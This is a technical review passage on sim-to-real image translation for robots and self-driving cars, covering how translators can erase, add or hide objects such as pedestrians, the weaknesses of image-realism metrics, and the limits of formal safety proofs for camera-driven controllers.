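Translation can also be inconsistent between consecutive frames. A translator of this type shrinks the image internally, often by a factor of four. Moving the input by four pixels then only shifts the output, but moving it by one, two or three can change the output considerably. Textures may therefore flicker as the robot moves, and the robot may hesitate. VR-Goggles reduces flicker by adding a *shift loss* to CycleGAN, which penalises any difference between translating a shifted image and shifting a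 translated one. This loss does not correct steady errors, which are the greater danger for the braking car. A translator that draws every obstacle 10% too small, wherever it appears, can have a shift loss of zero.

In a real office, a small wheeled robot had to find and approach chairs. It never succeeded without a translator, but succeeded in 60% of runs with CycleGAN and in all of them with VR-Goggles, though the paper does not give the number of runs. The robot completed 13 control cycles a second. That is fast enough for an indoor robot, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 1.5 m per cycle, three-quarters of the 2 m margin in the braking example. Processors have become faster since then, but translators have also grown much larger.

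Zhang and colleagues counted collisions only in the CARLA simulator, where the translator converted unfamiliar heavy rain into weather the policy had trained on. In the hardest task, a policy trained in three kinds of weather drove 0.16 km between collisions with fixed objects without a translator, 0.77 km with CycleGAN and 1.26 km with VR-Goggles. However, the car hit pedestrians more often with VR-Goggles, once every 4.67 km, than with CycleGAN, once every 7.29 km. The team suspects that many runs ended in other crashes before the car met difficult pedestrians. All the images were rendered, so these results don't directly show how the policy would drive with a real camera.

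### Pairs made entirely in simulation

James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, used only simulated images to train a translator for use at deployment. They rendered each moment of a simulated run twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a plain standard style, with a fixed colour for each part of the robot arm. Their *randomised-to-canonical network* learned to turn the first image into the second, and also to produce the matching depth map and object outlines. They hoped it would translate a real photograph in the same way, as if the photograph were one more random variation.

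This removes the ambiguity in CycleGAN, because the simulator supplies the correct output for every training image. If the translator drew an obstacle 10% too large, the loss would rise directly. But nothing in training checks the translator on real photographs. In the team's real trials, stray marks near the gripper could look like a held object, so the arm rarely noticed when it had missed a grasp and rarely tried again.

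Rao and colleagues later tested RL-CycleGAN with the same type of arm and learning algorithm, which allows a rough comparison between the two placements. Each robot attempted 102 grasps of unfamiliar objects. The policies themselves trained only in simulation.

| Method | Where the translator runs | Real grasps used to train the translator | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | No translator | None | 21% |
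| Domain randomisation | No translator | None | 37% |
| CycleGAN | In training | 580,000 | 61% |
| RL-CycleGAN | In training | 580,000 | 70% |
| Randomised-to-canonical network | On the robot | None | 70% |

The last two methods were equally successful, but one needed a very large collection of real grasps and the other needed an extra network running on every frame. Training on just 5,000 further grasps on real robots narrowed the differences. The policy with the randomised-to-canonical network then reached 91% success, and the policies trained with domain randomisation alone reached 77–85%.

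All these figures are several years old, and they measure only whether the arm picked something up. A gripper that closes on air and one that strikes the side of the bin both count as failed grasps. Rao and colleagues and James and colleagues did not count collisions separately, so we cannot tell from their trials whether arms that grasped better also moved more safely.

### In testing: supplying the evidence

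When a translator produces the images for a test, its errors can make a safe robot fail or, more worryingly, an unsafe one pass. For example, the car that learned distance from R's oversized obstacles would pass in a simulator that also uses R. A simulated obstacle at 27 m looks as if it were 24.5 m away, but the network has learned to report 27 m for that image, so the car stops with 2 m to spare. On the road, the same network overestimates the distance to real obstacles, so the car brakes too late and crashes. Using the same translator for training and testing gives false confidence because its errors cancel out in every test.

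Open tools now make it easy to use generated sensor data for both training and evaluation. NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) offers three models for this, based on the open *Cosmos 3* (2026) family. One turns the state of an external simulator into realistic video while a policy is running. Another generates matching views from several car cameras, together with lidar readings. The third predicts what a camera would record after a given series of robot actions, without a separate simulator to compute the motion. With an external simulator, engineers can examine physics and appearance errors separately. A model that predicts both at once can get either wrong, and engineers may not be able to tell which from the video.

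These models can also delay the images in a closed-loop test, because they generate frames in groups of at least four and need the simulator's state for the whole group before they start. The simulated car has therefore already moved through the whole group by the time the policy receives the first frame. At twenty frames a second, that frame is at least 0.15 seconds old, and a car at 20 m/s travels 3 m in that time. A safe policy could fail the test because of this delay, which the real car does not have.

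*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation with Content Preserving Perspective* (Safayani, Mirzapour and colleagues, 2025), a review of nearly 70 translation models, notes that diffusion models can produce different outputs from the same input. This variety is useful in training, but in testing, the same simulated scene might lead to a pass with one random starting point and a collision with another, so a single run is not enough to test a scene.

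NVIDIA evaluated its models on image quality, speed, and how closely they follow their guides. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* acknowledges that the models' usefulness for testing policies needs separate closed-loop validation. The paired runs on the California test track are a good example of how to do that validation.

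## Can an image translator add, remove or hide what safety depends on?

An image translator can do all three. Researchers have documented translators that removed tumours from medical scans, turned sky into trees, lost lane markings and made pedestrians face the wrong way. The results often looked realistic, and the usual realism scores did little to reveal the errors. Newer translators follow the simulated scene more closely, but they still make up whatever the input doesn't specify.

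### Why matching the look can change the content

Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of a simulator's frames but in only 2% of the real photographs that engineers use to train a translator. If the translator's output matches the photographs exactly, 2% of its frames contain pedestrians. Let e be the share of all frames from which it erases the pedestrians, and a the share of all frames in which it adds pedestrians to an empty scene. Then

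10% − e + a = 2%

so e equals 8% plus a. The translator must erase the pedestrians from at least 8% of all frames, which is four-fifths of the frames that had them. If it also adds pedestrians to some empty scenes, it has to erase even more. With the two percentages reversed, it would have to add pedestrians to at least 8% of frames.

Real translators never match the photographs exactly, and losses such as CycleGAN's round-trip loss discourage large changes. The sum therefore shows only the direction in which training pushes the translator. If pedestrians are more common in translated frames than in photographs, the discriminator can learn to treat a pedestrian as evidence that a frame is fake. This mismatch is hard to avoid in safety work, where engineers fill simulated scenes with hazards because those hazards are rare on the road.

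The same thing happens with driving images. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) studied translation from the video game Grand Theft Auto V to Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. The game images contain more sky and the photographs more trees, and existing translators turned patches of sky into vegetation. Differences in where objects appear also cause errors. According to *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021), the photographs often have trees at the top and a star logo on the car's bonnet at the bottom, so translators added both to the game scenes. A tree in the sky is unlikely to cause a crash, but the adversarial loss does not treat removing a pedestrian as a different kind of error.

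### Two early demonstrations

In the clearest experiment on this effect, Cohen, Luck and Honari trained CycleGAN to turn one type of brain MRI scan into another (*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, 2018). Half of the input scans showed tumours. The share of target scans with tumours rose in steps from 0% to 100%, and the team trained a separate translator at each step. They then translated 300 new scans and used a classifier to look for tumours in the results.

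As the share of target scans with tumours rose, the classifier found tumours in more of the translated scans, whether or not the patient had one. CycleGAN removed tumours from ill patients' scans when the target set had none, and added them to healthy brains when every target scan had one. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the example images show the same trend.

A simpler translator, which had no discriminator and only minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct scan, showed the least bias. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because it trained on matched pairs, so its input and target sets always had the same share of tumours, whereas CycleGAN's usually did not. It also failed on tumours when its training set contained none. Cohen and colleagues advised against using translated scans for diagnosis, though they did not object to using them as extra training data. A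 policy that drives on translated camera images relies on them much as a doctor relies on translated scans to make a diagnosis.

CycleGAN's round trip is meant to prevent such losses, since a translator cannot restore an object it has deleted, but the translator can hide details instead of deleting them. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the reconstructed photograph had every dot in the right place.

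The generator encoded the dots in the map as faint, fine-grained variations in colour. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and JPEG compression destroyed it. A translator could encode an erased pedestrian in the same way, so that it reappears after the round trip and the cycle-consistency loss stays close to zero. A policy trained on translated images might learn to use such a signal, which no real camera would supply, although Chu and colleagues did not test that. Their result suggests checking for hidden signals by adding slight noise to the translated image before translating it back. If the pedestrian returns only without the noise, the translator has hidden it.

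### How newer translators fill in the gaps

These experiments are dated, since few engineers would now choose a plain CycleGAN. Diffusion translators follow a guide such as a depth map, so they are less likely to erase a pedestrian whose outline is in it. But they still have to fill in anything missing from the guide.

Results therefore depend heavily on the guide. *NeuralSRender* (2026) describes a translator for scenes from the CARLA simulator and compares several guides by training object detectors on the translated images and testing them on real photographs. Detectors trained on the original renders scored 16.7. Translation lowered the score to 14.7 when a depth map was the only guide, and raised it to 19.4 when the guide was a fuller set of the simulator's image layers. The depth-only images were still better than the renders for labelling each pixel by type, so a translator can evidently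 preserve enough for one task while harming another.

Translators can also still add things to a scene. In one test, *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) used its translator to make real images look simulated. The paper highlights newly generated lane markings and real trees replaced by simulated ones, and concludes from example images that the model preserved the scene's meaning. An invented lane marking could be as dangerous as a missing one for a policy that steers by lane markings.

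### Pedestrians who face the wrong way

The most careful measurement of such errors is *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026), which tested Cosmos-Transfer2.5, the NVIDIA video translator described earlier, on CARLA scenes with pedestrians and cyclists. A depth map shows where a person is and roughly what shape they are, but it barely distinguishes their front from their back, or their left leg from their right.

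CARLA records the exact position of every joint, so the researchers could calculate where each shoulder, knee and ankle should appear in the translated frame. A separate network located the joints in that frame, and each estimate counted as correct if it was within half a torso length of the joint's true position. The researchers looked for a person everywhere the simulator had placed one, so a pedestrian who vanished in translation counted as a failure. The test covered 600 video clips and 16,217 views of people.

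BodyBridge, the team's own method, adds a second guide. The software fits a standard body model to each simulated person and colours every visible point by its position on that body, from left to right and front to back, so a chest and a back have different colours even if their outlines match. In training, errors on people counted five times as much as errors elsewhere in the frame.

| Measure | Depth map only | With body guide |
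|---|---|---|
| Joints in the right place, under 15 m | 67% | 81% |
| Joints in the right place, 15–30 m | 41% | 51% |
| People found, under 15 m | 91% | 94% |
| People found, 15–30 m | 64% | 68% |
| People found, beyond 30 m | 23% | 17% |
| Facing the wrong way, under 15 m | 53% | 16% |

When given only the depth map, the translator made people face the wrong way about half the time, no better than chance. The direction switched between right and wrong only about once every eight frames, or half a second of video, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m. A driving system might use the direction a pedestrian is facing to predict whether they will step into the road, so a test of a pedestrian who has not noticed the car could become a test of one who is looking straight at it. Azer and Flohr did not run a driving system, so we don't know how often these errors would change a test's verdict.

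Some of these errors come from the network that locates joints, which also makes mistakes on untranslated frames. Beyond 30 m, it placed only 12% of joints correctly even in the original renders, so the measurement shows little about the translator at that range. This matters for safety because the braking car in the earlier example has to react at 27 m, close to that limit.

The team also tested whether accurate bodies in the translated frames improve a detector's performance on real images. They trained a pedestrian detector on real images plus about 900 translated frames, then tested it on real street photographs from the KITTI dataset. They did this for each of nine versions of the translated frames, keeping the scenes and labels the same. Versions with more accurate bodies generally produced better detectors. The rank correlation between body accuracy and detector performance was 0.81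 on one standard accuracy score and 0.86 on a stricter one, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

This does not prove that the bodies caused the difference, because the versions also differed in other aspects of appearance. When given only depth, for example, the translator drew less accurate bodies than one of the alternatives but lowered the stricter score slightly less. None of the five versions with individually published results did better than real images alone. BodyBridge lowered the main score by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst version lowered it by about 0.03.

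In another test, the researchers replaced some or all of the simulated training clips with real video, for which they had only estimated body positions. As the share of real video rose, the people looked steadily more like those in real photographs, but the share of nearby joints in the right place fell from 81% with no real video to 74% with two-thirds and 69% with all real video. Choosing a version by appearance would therefore have meant choosing the one with the least accurate bodies.

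### Better lane keeping in translated images

Few studies test a driving system in closed loop on translated images. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (Pahk, Shim and colleagues, 2022) did so in a CARLA replica of a Korean test track. With the default settings, the translator bent the lane markings and produced nearly the same image for every frame. The team retrained it with four settings of one loss and kept the version whose images had edges that best matched those in the original renders.

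With the chosen version, the lane-keeping system completed every lap. Without translation it failed twice, and the paper gives its success rate as 80% in one place and 71.4% in another. The translated images also helped the car stay closer to the middle of the lane in sharp bends. When the car started off-centre on a straight, it recovered from seven of ten positions with translation and from four without.

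Pahk and colleagues interpret this as driving that is closer to reality. But they measured the car's distance from an ideal path along the middle of the lane, and a car that stays closer to that path in simulation is not necessarily driving more like the real one. If the real car also struggles in sharp bends, the translator has removed simulated errors that correctly warned of the problem.

A plausible cause of the improvement is that the translator learned to sharpen lane markings, because they were faint in the simulator and clear on the real track. That correction suits this track, but on a replica of a road with worn paint, the same translator might make the lines look fresh. The test would then no longer show whether the car can cope with worn markings.

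### Realism scores and driving behaviour

Engineers usually judge translators by image scores. Some scores compare a translated image with a matching real one. Mean squared error and the related peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compare them pixel by pixel, while the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. Other scores, such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the kernel inception distance (KID), compare two sets of images using features from an image-recognition network. Jia and colleagues point out a basic flaw in these set-level scores. If the simulated and real scenes contain different things, a faithful translation should not match the real set, so a translator can improve its score by changing the content.

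In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) checked 13 scores against the behaviour of two networks, one that detects vehicles and one that steers a model car. They translated images with CycleGAN and with pix2pix, which trains on matched pairs, using each at three stages of training. For each translated image, they compared the network's error with its error on the matching real photograph.

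SSIM, PSNR and mean squared error were unreliable guides to prediction error. Images with better scores tended to produce smaller steering errors in lane keeping with CycleGAN, but larger errors in vehicle detection with pix2pix. No set-level score, including FID and KID, was significantly related to prediction error in both tasks, though a real relationship would have been hard to detect with only six translator versions to compare.

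The most consistent score was one the researchers adapted to each task. A network labels the pixels of the translated image, and the score counts disagreements with the correct labels for one type of object, which was vehicles for vehicle detection and road for lane keeping. The score's correlation with prediction error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 for vehicle detection and from 0.31 to 0.44 for lane keeping. Even the highest correlation, when squared, explains only about a third of the variation in error. The researchers also tested only single images, so the results don't show how errors would build up as a car drives.

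Later work supports the doubts about FID. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, compared several ways of feeding rendered street scenes into a diffusion model. One had an FID of 22.1, where lower is better, but lost thin structures such as lane markings. Another had a worse FID of 57.2, because its images still looked rendered, but kept the road layout closely.

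FID can still be useful for ranking translators. In *Component-Aware Structure-Preserving Style Transfer for Satellite Visual Sim2Real Data Construction*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five translators on rendered images of a satellite, trained networks on the translated images to estimate the satellite's position and angle, and tested the networks on real photographs of a model satellite. FID ranked the translators in almost the right order, but it did not show that three of them were worse than no translation. Networks trained on untranslated renders gave accurate estimates for 11.1% of the photographs, compared with 8.5% for CycleGAN and 4.4% for the worst translator.

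### Constraining the translator

One defence is to choose training images so that pedestrians are equally common in both sets. *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* applies a version of this idea to small patches, pairing similar ones from the game and the photographs before the discriminator compares them. Balancing works only for features someone thought to balance. If pedestrians are equally common in both sets but children are rarer in the photographs, training still pushes the translator to turn children into adults.

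Another approach is to penalise changes of content directly. Jia and colleagues added a loss that discourages the translator from changing what the output depicts when the input changes only slightly. When they turned label maps into street photographs, this raised the share of pixels with the right content to 81%, from 75% for the best earlier method. When they turned images from the video game into street photographs, the share was 67%, against 66% for CycleGAN, and the new method scored slightly below CycleGAN on a measure that gives rare objects more weight.

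A simulator can supply the exact outlines of objects, which makes stricter constraints on the translator possible. Xie and colleagues translated each part of the satellite separately, penalised any change in its edges, and pasted the result onto the original background. The outlines of the parts in the translated images overlapped the originals by 95%, compared with 82% when the translator did not have the outlines. Their images also produced the best position estimates, of which 26% were accurate. They used the same 100 photographs to set the target appearance and to run the final test, so the result may not hold for other cameras or lighting.

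All such constraints protect only what they describe. If a constraint only keeps a pedestrian's bounding box in place, the translator can still turn the pedestrian round. BodyBridge prevents most changes of this kind, but its standard body model does not fully represent children, loose clothing, carried objects or mobility aids, so its guidance may be poor for a child or someone with a walking frame. Very tight constraints leave most of the perception gap in place, because the translator can change almost nothing.

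### Checking the translated frames

Engineers can also check each translated frame by running a detector on it and comparing the output with the simulator's record of what is in the scene. This should catch a pedestrian the translator has removed or a car it has added.

A disagreement can be hard to interpret. Lim and colleagues rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator, translated the resulting images, and ran three detectors trained on real images. The detectors achieved 59–69% of their original-recording scores on the translated frames, up from 48–58% on the untranslated renders. Some of the remaining loss came from the rebuilding, which misplaced the corners of vehicles by more than half a metre on average. A missed car might therefore result from an error in the replica, the translator or the detector. Running the same detector on the untranslated frames, as Azer and Flohr did with their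 joint-locating network, helps to separate these causes. However, checking only that a pedestrian is present would not reveal that the pedestrian faces the wrong way.

Good results in training do not show that translated frames are reliable enough for testing either. A detector that Lim and colleagues trained only on translated frames scored 90% as high as one trained on the real recordings. But training can tolerate some spoiled frames among thousands of good ones, while a single spoiled frame may decide the result of a test.

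Engineers can discard the frames that a check flags. Lambertenghi and Stocco suggest combining their scores with filters for unsuitable inputs, but leave this to future work. Even a perfect filter could bias a test if translation spoils hard scenes more often than easy ones. Suppose a suite has 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian, of which 200 are hard because the person is distant or in shadow. The policy fails in 10% of the hard scenes and in none of the easy ones, so its true failure rate is 2%. If translation spoils half of the hard scenes and 5% of the easy ones, discarding them leaves 100 hard scenes and 760 easy ones. The measured failure rate drops to about 1.2%, although every remaining frame is correct. Engineers should therefore report what they discarded, and repair or replace those scenes where they can. In closed-loop tests they cannot drop individual frames, because the car needs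 an image at every step.

Comparing the policy's action before and after translation needs no separate detector. If the policy brakes for the rendered frame but not for the translated one, the translator may have erased something. But a good translator should sometimes change the action. In the model-car tests described earlier, the camera-only network crashed on rendered images and drove safely on real ones, so a faithful translation would have had to change the network's actions. Matching actions are weak evidence too, because the policy may ignore the same pedestrian in both frames, or the translator may have erased someone on the pavement who does not affect the current action but will step out two seconds later.

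Running the policy for a whole lap would catch some of these delayed effects. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which describes a miniature car, compares translators this way. A policy trained on real images drove round a simulated copy of the track, and with the best translator its average distance from the route fell from 28.0 cm to 13.1 cm. Like the Korean lane-keeping study, this method favours translators that make driving easier, including any that remove a real difficulty. Lambertenghi and Stocco used a better reference, the policy's action on a real photograph of the same scene. They had to match simulated and real frames by hand to get 197 pairs for their lane-keeping test.

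## What does a proof about a camera-driven controller cover?

Tests on translated frames and laps around a simulated track cover only the runs that someone tries. A proof can cover every starting position and speed in a range and every image in a set, including untested combinations. For a camera-driven controller, however, those images come from a model of the camera. The proof applies to the real machine only if the real camera's images, or at least the actions they trigger, stay within the bounds computed from the model. Researchers have proved a good deal about such models, but they have only assumed that condition or checked it on samples.

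### Why nobody can list the real images

To prove that a network never misjudges an obstacle 5 m ahead, an engineer first has to state which images show an obstacle at that distance. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, explain that this is hard because the image depends on the appearance of the car in front, the weather and everything else on the road, as well as the distance. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, find no established way to model the range of images that a real system might encounter.

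One way around the problem is to take a single photograph and let every pixel vary slightly. This describes faint noise well, but it misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. It also handles camera movement poorly. According to Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, a slight turn can change every pixel, so pixel bounds wide enough to include the turned view would be too loose to prove anything.

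A perception surrogate replaces the camera's function h(s, ξ) with a neural network g(s, z), where s is still the state. The *latent variables* z are a short list of numbers that represent whatever makes two pictures of the same state differ. Each number stays within a fixed range, and together these ranges form a set Z. Engineers can then try to prove a precise statement about every image that g can generate.

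The surrogate also makes the problem much smaller. Its output feeds into the policy, so the two networks form one network that turns the state s and the latent variables z into an action. In the taxiing problem that Katz and colleagues studied, the policy receives 128 pixels, but the combined network has only four inputs, two state variables and two latent variables. Dividing each state variable into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells to check, whereas dividing each of the 128 pixels into two intervals would give about 3 × 10³⁸.

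### How the proof works

A typical proof for the braking car has five steps:

1. Divide the starting states into small cells. One cell might contain every distance from 26.4 to 27.0 m combined with every speed from 19.8 to 20.1 m/s.
2. Compute bounds on each pixel that hold for every image g can generate, for any state in the cell and any z in Z.
3. Pass those bounds through the policy to get a range that contains every possible action.
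4. Combine the actions with the physics to get a range that contains every possible next state.
5. Repeat from that range until the car has certainly stopped or might have hit the obstacle.

Steps 2 and 3 use ordinary arithmetic on ranges. Suppose one unit in the network doubles pixel A, subtracts pixel B, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If A is between 0.2 and 0.4 and B is between 0.5 and 0.6, the output is between 0 and 0.3. This range includes every possible output but may be wider than necessary, because the calculation treats A and B as varying independently. If both pixels brighten together as the obstacle gets closer, the output never exceeds 0.2.

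More careful methods keep track of such links but take longer to run. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods on a simulated braking car. The simplest took 0.13 seconds per starting range, but its bounds on the safety margin were nearly ten times as wide as those of the tightest method, which took 149 seconds.

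For step 4, suppose the policy's braking command in the example cell lies between 60% and 100%. In the benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use, that range gives a deceleration of 5.8 to 7.9 m/s². After one step of 0.05 seconds, the distance is between 25.4 and 26.0 m and the speed is between 19.4 and 19.8 m/s. The width of the speed range has grown from 0.3 to 0.4 m/s in that one step, and the proof may have to continue for 238 steps.

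If the range eventually includes a collision, the proof attempt fails, but the car may still be safe, because loose bounds can include collisions that could never happen. Verifiers therefore also run ordinary simulations from inside the cell to look for a definite crash. Each cell ends up proved safe, shown to contain a failure, or undecided.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Katz and colleagues applied this method to a small aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s using a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre of the runway and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The team took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200 m stretch of runway, and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They trained the surrogate as a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator is trained against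 a discriminator, as in CycleGAN. They then trained a second network to copy the generator and made it small enough for verification tools to handle.

The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The aircraft also settles near the centre line within 16 seconds if its initial heading is within 10° of straight. The starting states on the runway that the proof left undecided were near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn back.

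Since these guarantees cover only the generator's images, the team measured how well those images matched the training set. For each training image, a verification tool searched for the closest image that the generator could produce in the same state. The distance between two images was the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so changing a single pixel from white to black gave a distance of 1. The test showed that an alternative small generator left out large sections of the dashes on the centre line. In the chosen generator's worst match, only the angle of the runway's edge line differed slightly from the training image.

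The proof needs the test because a poor surrogate can make the proof easier: a generator that produces only a few kinds of image gives the controller fewer chances to fail. Engineers also decide how much variation to include. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latent variables between −1 and 1, but cut the range to ±0.8 for the proof because images near the ends had odd artefacts. The cut was reasonable because it barely affected the match with the training images. But the training images were simulated, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work.

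### Ten thousand braking cells

Cai and colleagues next studied emergency braking. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 10,000 cells and tried to prove, for each cell, that the car stops before it hits a stationary vehicle. The simplest version of their method could not prove any cell safe, even those where the car was barely moving and far from the obstacle.

The cause was rounding. After each step, the method expanded the range of possible states to fill whole cells, which were 0.6 m long. A car moving at 0.2 m/s covers only 1 cm in 0.05 seconds, but that is enough for the range to touch the next cell, so the method counted that whole cell as reachable and started the next step from the enlarged range. After a hundred steps, the computed range had reached the obstacle, although the car would have stopped within a tenth of a second.

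The team proved 384 cells safe by computing two steps at once before rounding, and 2,669 by computing three. Slowing the controller from 20 decisions a second to ten cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 7.4%, and slowing it to five cut the share to 3.5%. But the slower controllers drove slightly worse. The number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 1.7% at ten decisions a second and 4.4% at five, so a controller that is easier to verify is not necessarily safer. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues responded to this problem with a method for controllers that act continuously, and tested it on the taxiing aircraft.

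Akinwande and colleagues have now determined whether each cell of the greyscale braking benchmark is safe. They first simulate 5,000 random runs from each cell to look for crashes. If they find none, they compute bounds step by step and divide the cell further where the bounds are too loose. They can also work backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. If none of those states lies in the range computed from the starting cell, the cell is safe. The backward analysis settled 3,774 of the 6,536 cells that the team proved safe.

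| Surrogate | Verified by | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The controller does not cause most of the failures. The car's maximum deceleration is 7.93 m/s², so stopping from a speed v takes at least v² / 15.86 metres. About 31% of the combinations of distance and speed in the grid leave less room than that, so no controller could prevent a collision in those cases. The procedure also marks an entire cell as a failure if any run from it crashes, so some cells marked as failures contain safe states.

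The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the colour version. They estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The obstacle to a complete colour result is therefore mainly the amount of computation required, at least for this surrogate.

The completed proof, however, concerns the less realistic greyscale surrogate, which uses a GAN from Cai and colleagues with four latent variables that have no particular physical meaning. On frames from the CARLA simulator, the GAN's structural similarity score was 0.449, compared with 0.823 for the new colour surrogate. The comparison may put the GAN at a slight disadvantage, because its training images, which Cai and colleagues did not publish, may have shown different scenes.

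Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour surrogate on 32 × 32 frames from one CARLA town. If such a frame covered a 90° view, a car 1.8 m wide at 27 m would be about one pixel across, though the team cropped the frames first, which probably makes the car larger. The surrogate's only latent variable is the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead. The proof lets the sun move to any height at every step, so it covers sun movements that could not really happen. It does not cover rain, fog or a dirty lens.

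The team also replaced the benchmark's original colour network, which estimates the distance to the obstacle, with one that is easier to verify. In a trial limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and only ten with a network of the original type and size. But the replacement's average distance error was more than twice as large. A smaller limitation is that the team does not claim the bounds account for every rounding error in the software that computes them.

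### When the proof applies to a real camera

The formal guarantee that Akinwande and colleagues lack, linking the surrogate to the camera, would have to establish that, for every state s the proof covers and every real condition ξ,

h(s, ξ) ∈ g(s, Z)

Every real image must be one that the surrogate can generate in the same state. If this is true and the physics model is right, the proof also holds for the real car. The car starts in a state the proof covers. The surrogate can generate its first image, so its action is in the computed range of actions and its next state is in the computed range of next states. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and none of the computed ranges includes a collision, so the car does not collide.

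This condition is too strict to be useful as it stands. The colour surrogate has one latent variable, so in any given state it can generate only one sequence of images as the sun rises. A real frame of the same size has 3,072 pixel values and will almost never match one of those images exactly. Even on simulated frames held back from training, the typical pixel error was about 12% of the full brightness range.

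Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) relax the condition in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. They assume that every real image is within some distance ε of an image the surrogate can generate, and prove that safety carries over if the verifier also covers all images within ε of the surrogate's. Choosing ε is difficult. If every pixel could independently shift by 12% of the brightness range, the enlarged set might well include images in which a faint obstacle has disappeared, and the proof would probably fail.

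Their work is unusual in using real images. They adapted a surrogate trained in CARLA to a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city, using 400 hand-labelled photographs. They sampled 2,000 starting states rather than covering all of them, and tried to verify each one for every value of the latent variables. If all 2,000 passed, their formula would give 95% confidence that at least 97% of starting states drawn in the same way are safe. That figure depends on ε, which the team assumes rather than measures. They argue that enough training data and a flexible enough surrogate will make the assumption reasonable, but 400 photographs of one miniature city cannot establish a worst case for all conditions.

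A weaker condition follows from how the proof uses images. An image affects the car only through the action it triggers. Let C be the range of states at some step and U(C) the range of actions the verifier computed for it. For a proof that bounds each step separately, it is enough that

u(h(s, ξ)) ∈ U(C)

for every state s in C and every real condition ξ. Some tighter proofs also use the link between particular states and particular actions within C, and the real actions must then respect that link as well.

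The original braking example, in which the car brakes fully once the estimated distance falls to 27 m, illustrates the difference. Suppose the network overestimates distance by 0 to 1 m on the surrogate's images. When the obstacle is 25.5 m away, every estimate is between 25.5 and 26.5 m, so full braking is the only action in the computed range. Now suppose a smear on the real lens, which the surrogate cannot reproduce, leads to an estimate of 26.9 m. The image is outside the surrogate's set and the error is larger than any in the proof, but the car still brakes fully, so the proof still applies. If glare instead adds 3 m, the estimate is 28.5 m, the car doesn't brake, and the proof no longer applies.

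Pixel-by-pixel similarity between images is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof applies. The controller's action may stay the same when a large patch of sky looks unfamiliar, but change a lot when the few pixels that show a distant car are different.

The condition also has to hold at every step. If each real frame independently had a 99.9% chance of satisfying it, about one in five of the benchmark's 238-step runs would still contain at least one frame that did not. Such a frame might not cause a crash, but the proof would no longer rule one out. The model of the car's physics also needs checking. The braking benchmark allows for no disturbances, so the proof would not cover a car with worn tyres, even with a perfect camera.

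### Adding an image translator

Suppose engineers have verified a policy on rendered images and then add a translator F to the car, which makes each real image look rendered before the policy receives it. (The capital F keeps it apart from the physics, f.) The translator is there to bring real images closer to those the proof covers, so it may well help in practice. But the condition for the proof to apply is now

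F(h(s, ξ)) ∈ g(s, Z)

for every state the proof covers and every real condition, or at least that the translated image triggers an action in the computed range. This is a new claim about F, and the original proof contains no evidence for it.

The claim requires the translated image to belong to the surrogate's set for the *same* state. The translator from the earlier example draws obstacles too small, so that one 24.5 m away looks 27 m away. Even if its output is a flawless rendered image, it belongs to g(27 m, Z), while the proof requires an image from g(24.5 m, Z). A discriminator, or any other check that tests only whether the image looks rendered, would accept it.

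Engineers could try to include the translator, F, in the proof by training a second surrogate on real photographs, passing its images through F and then through the policy, and bounding the result. This proof would expose a translator that systematically shrinks obstacles, as long as the second surrogate rendered them at the right size. But engineers would still have to show that the real camera's images belong to the set the second surrogate can generate, so the proof would depend on an unproved claim about the camera instead of one about the translator.

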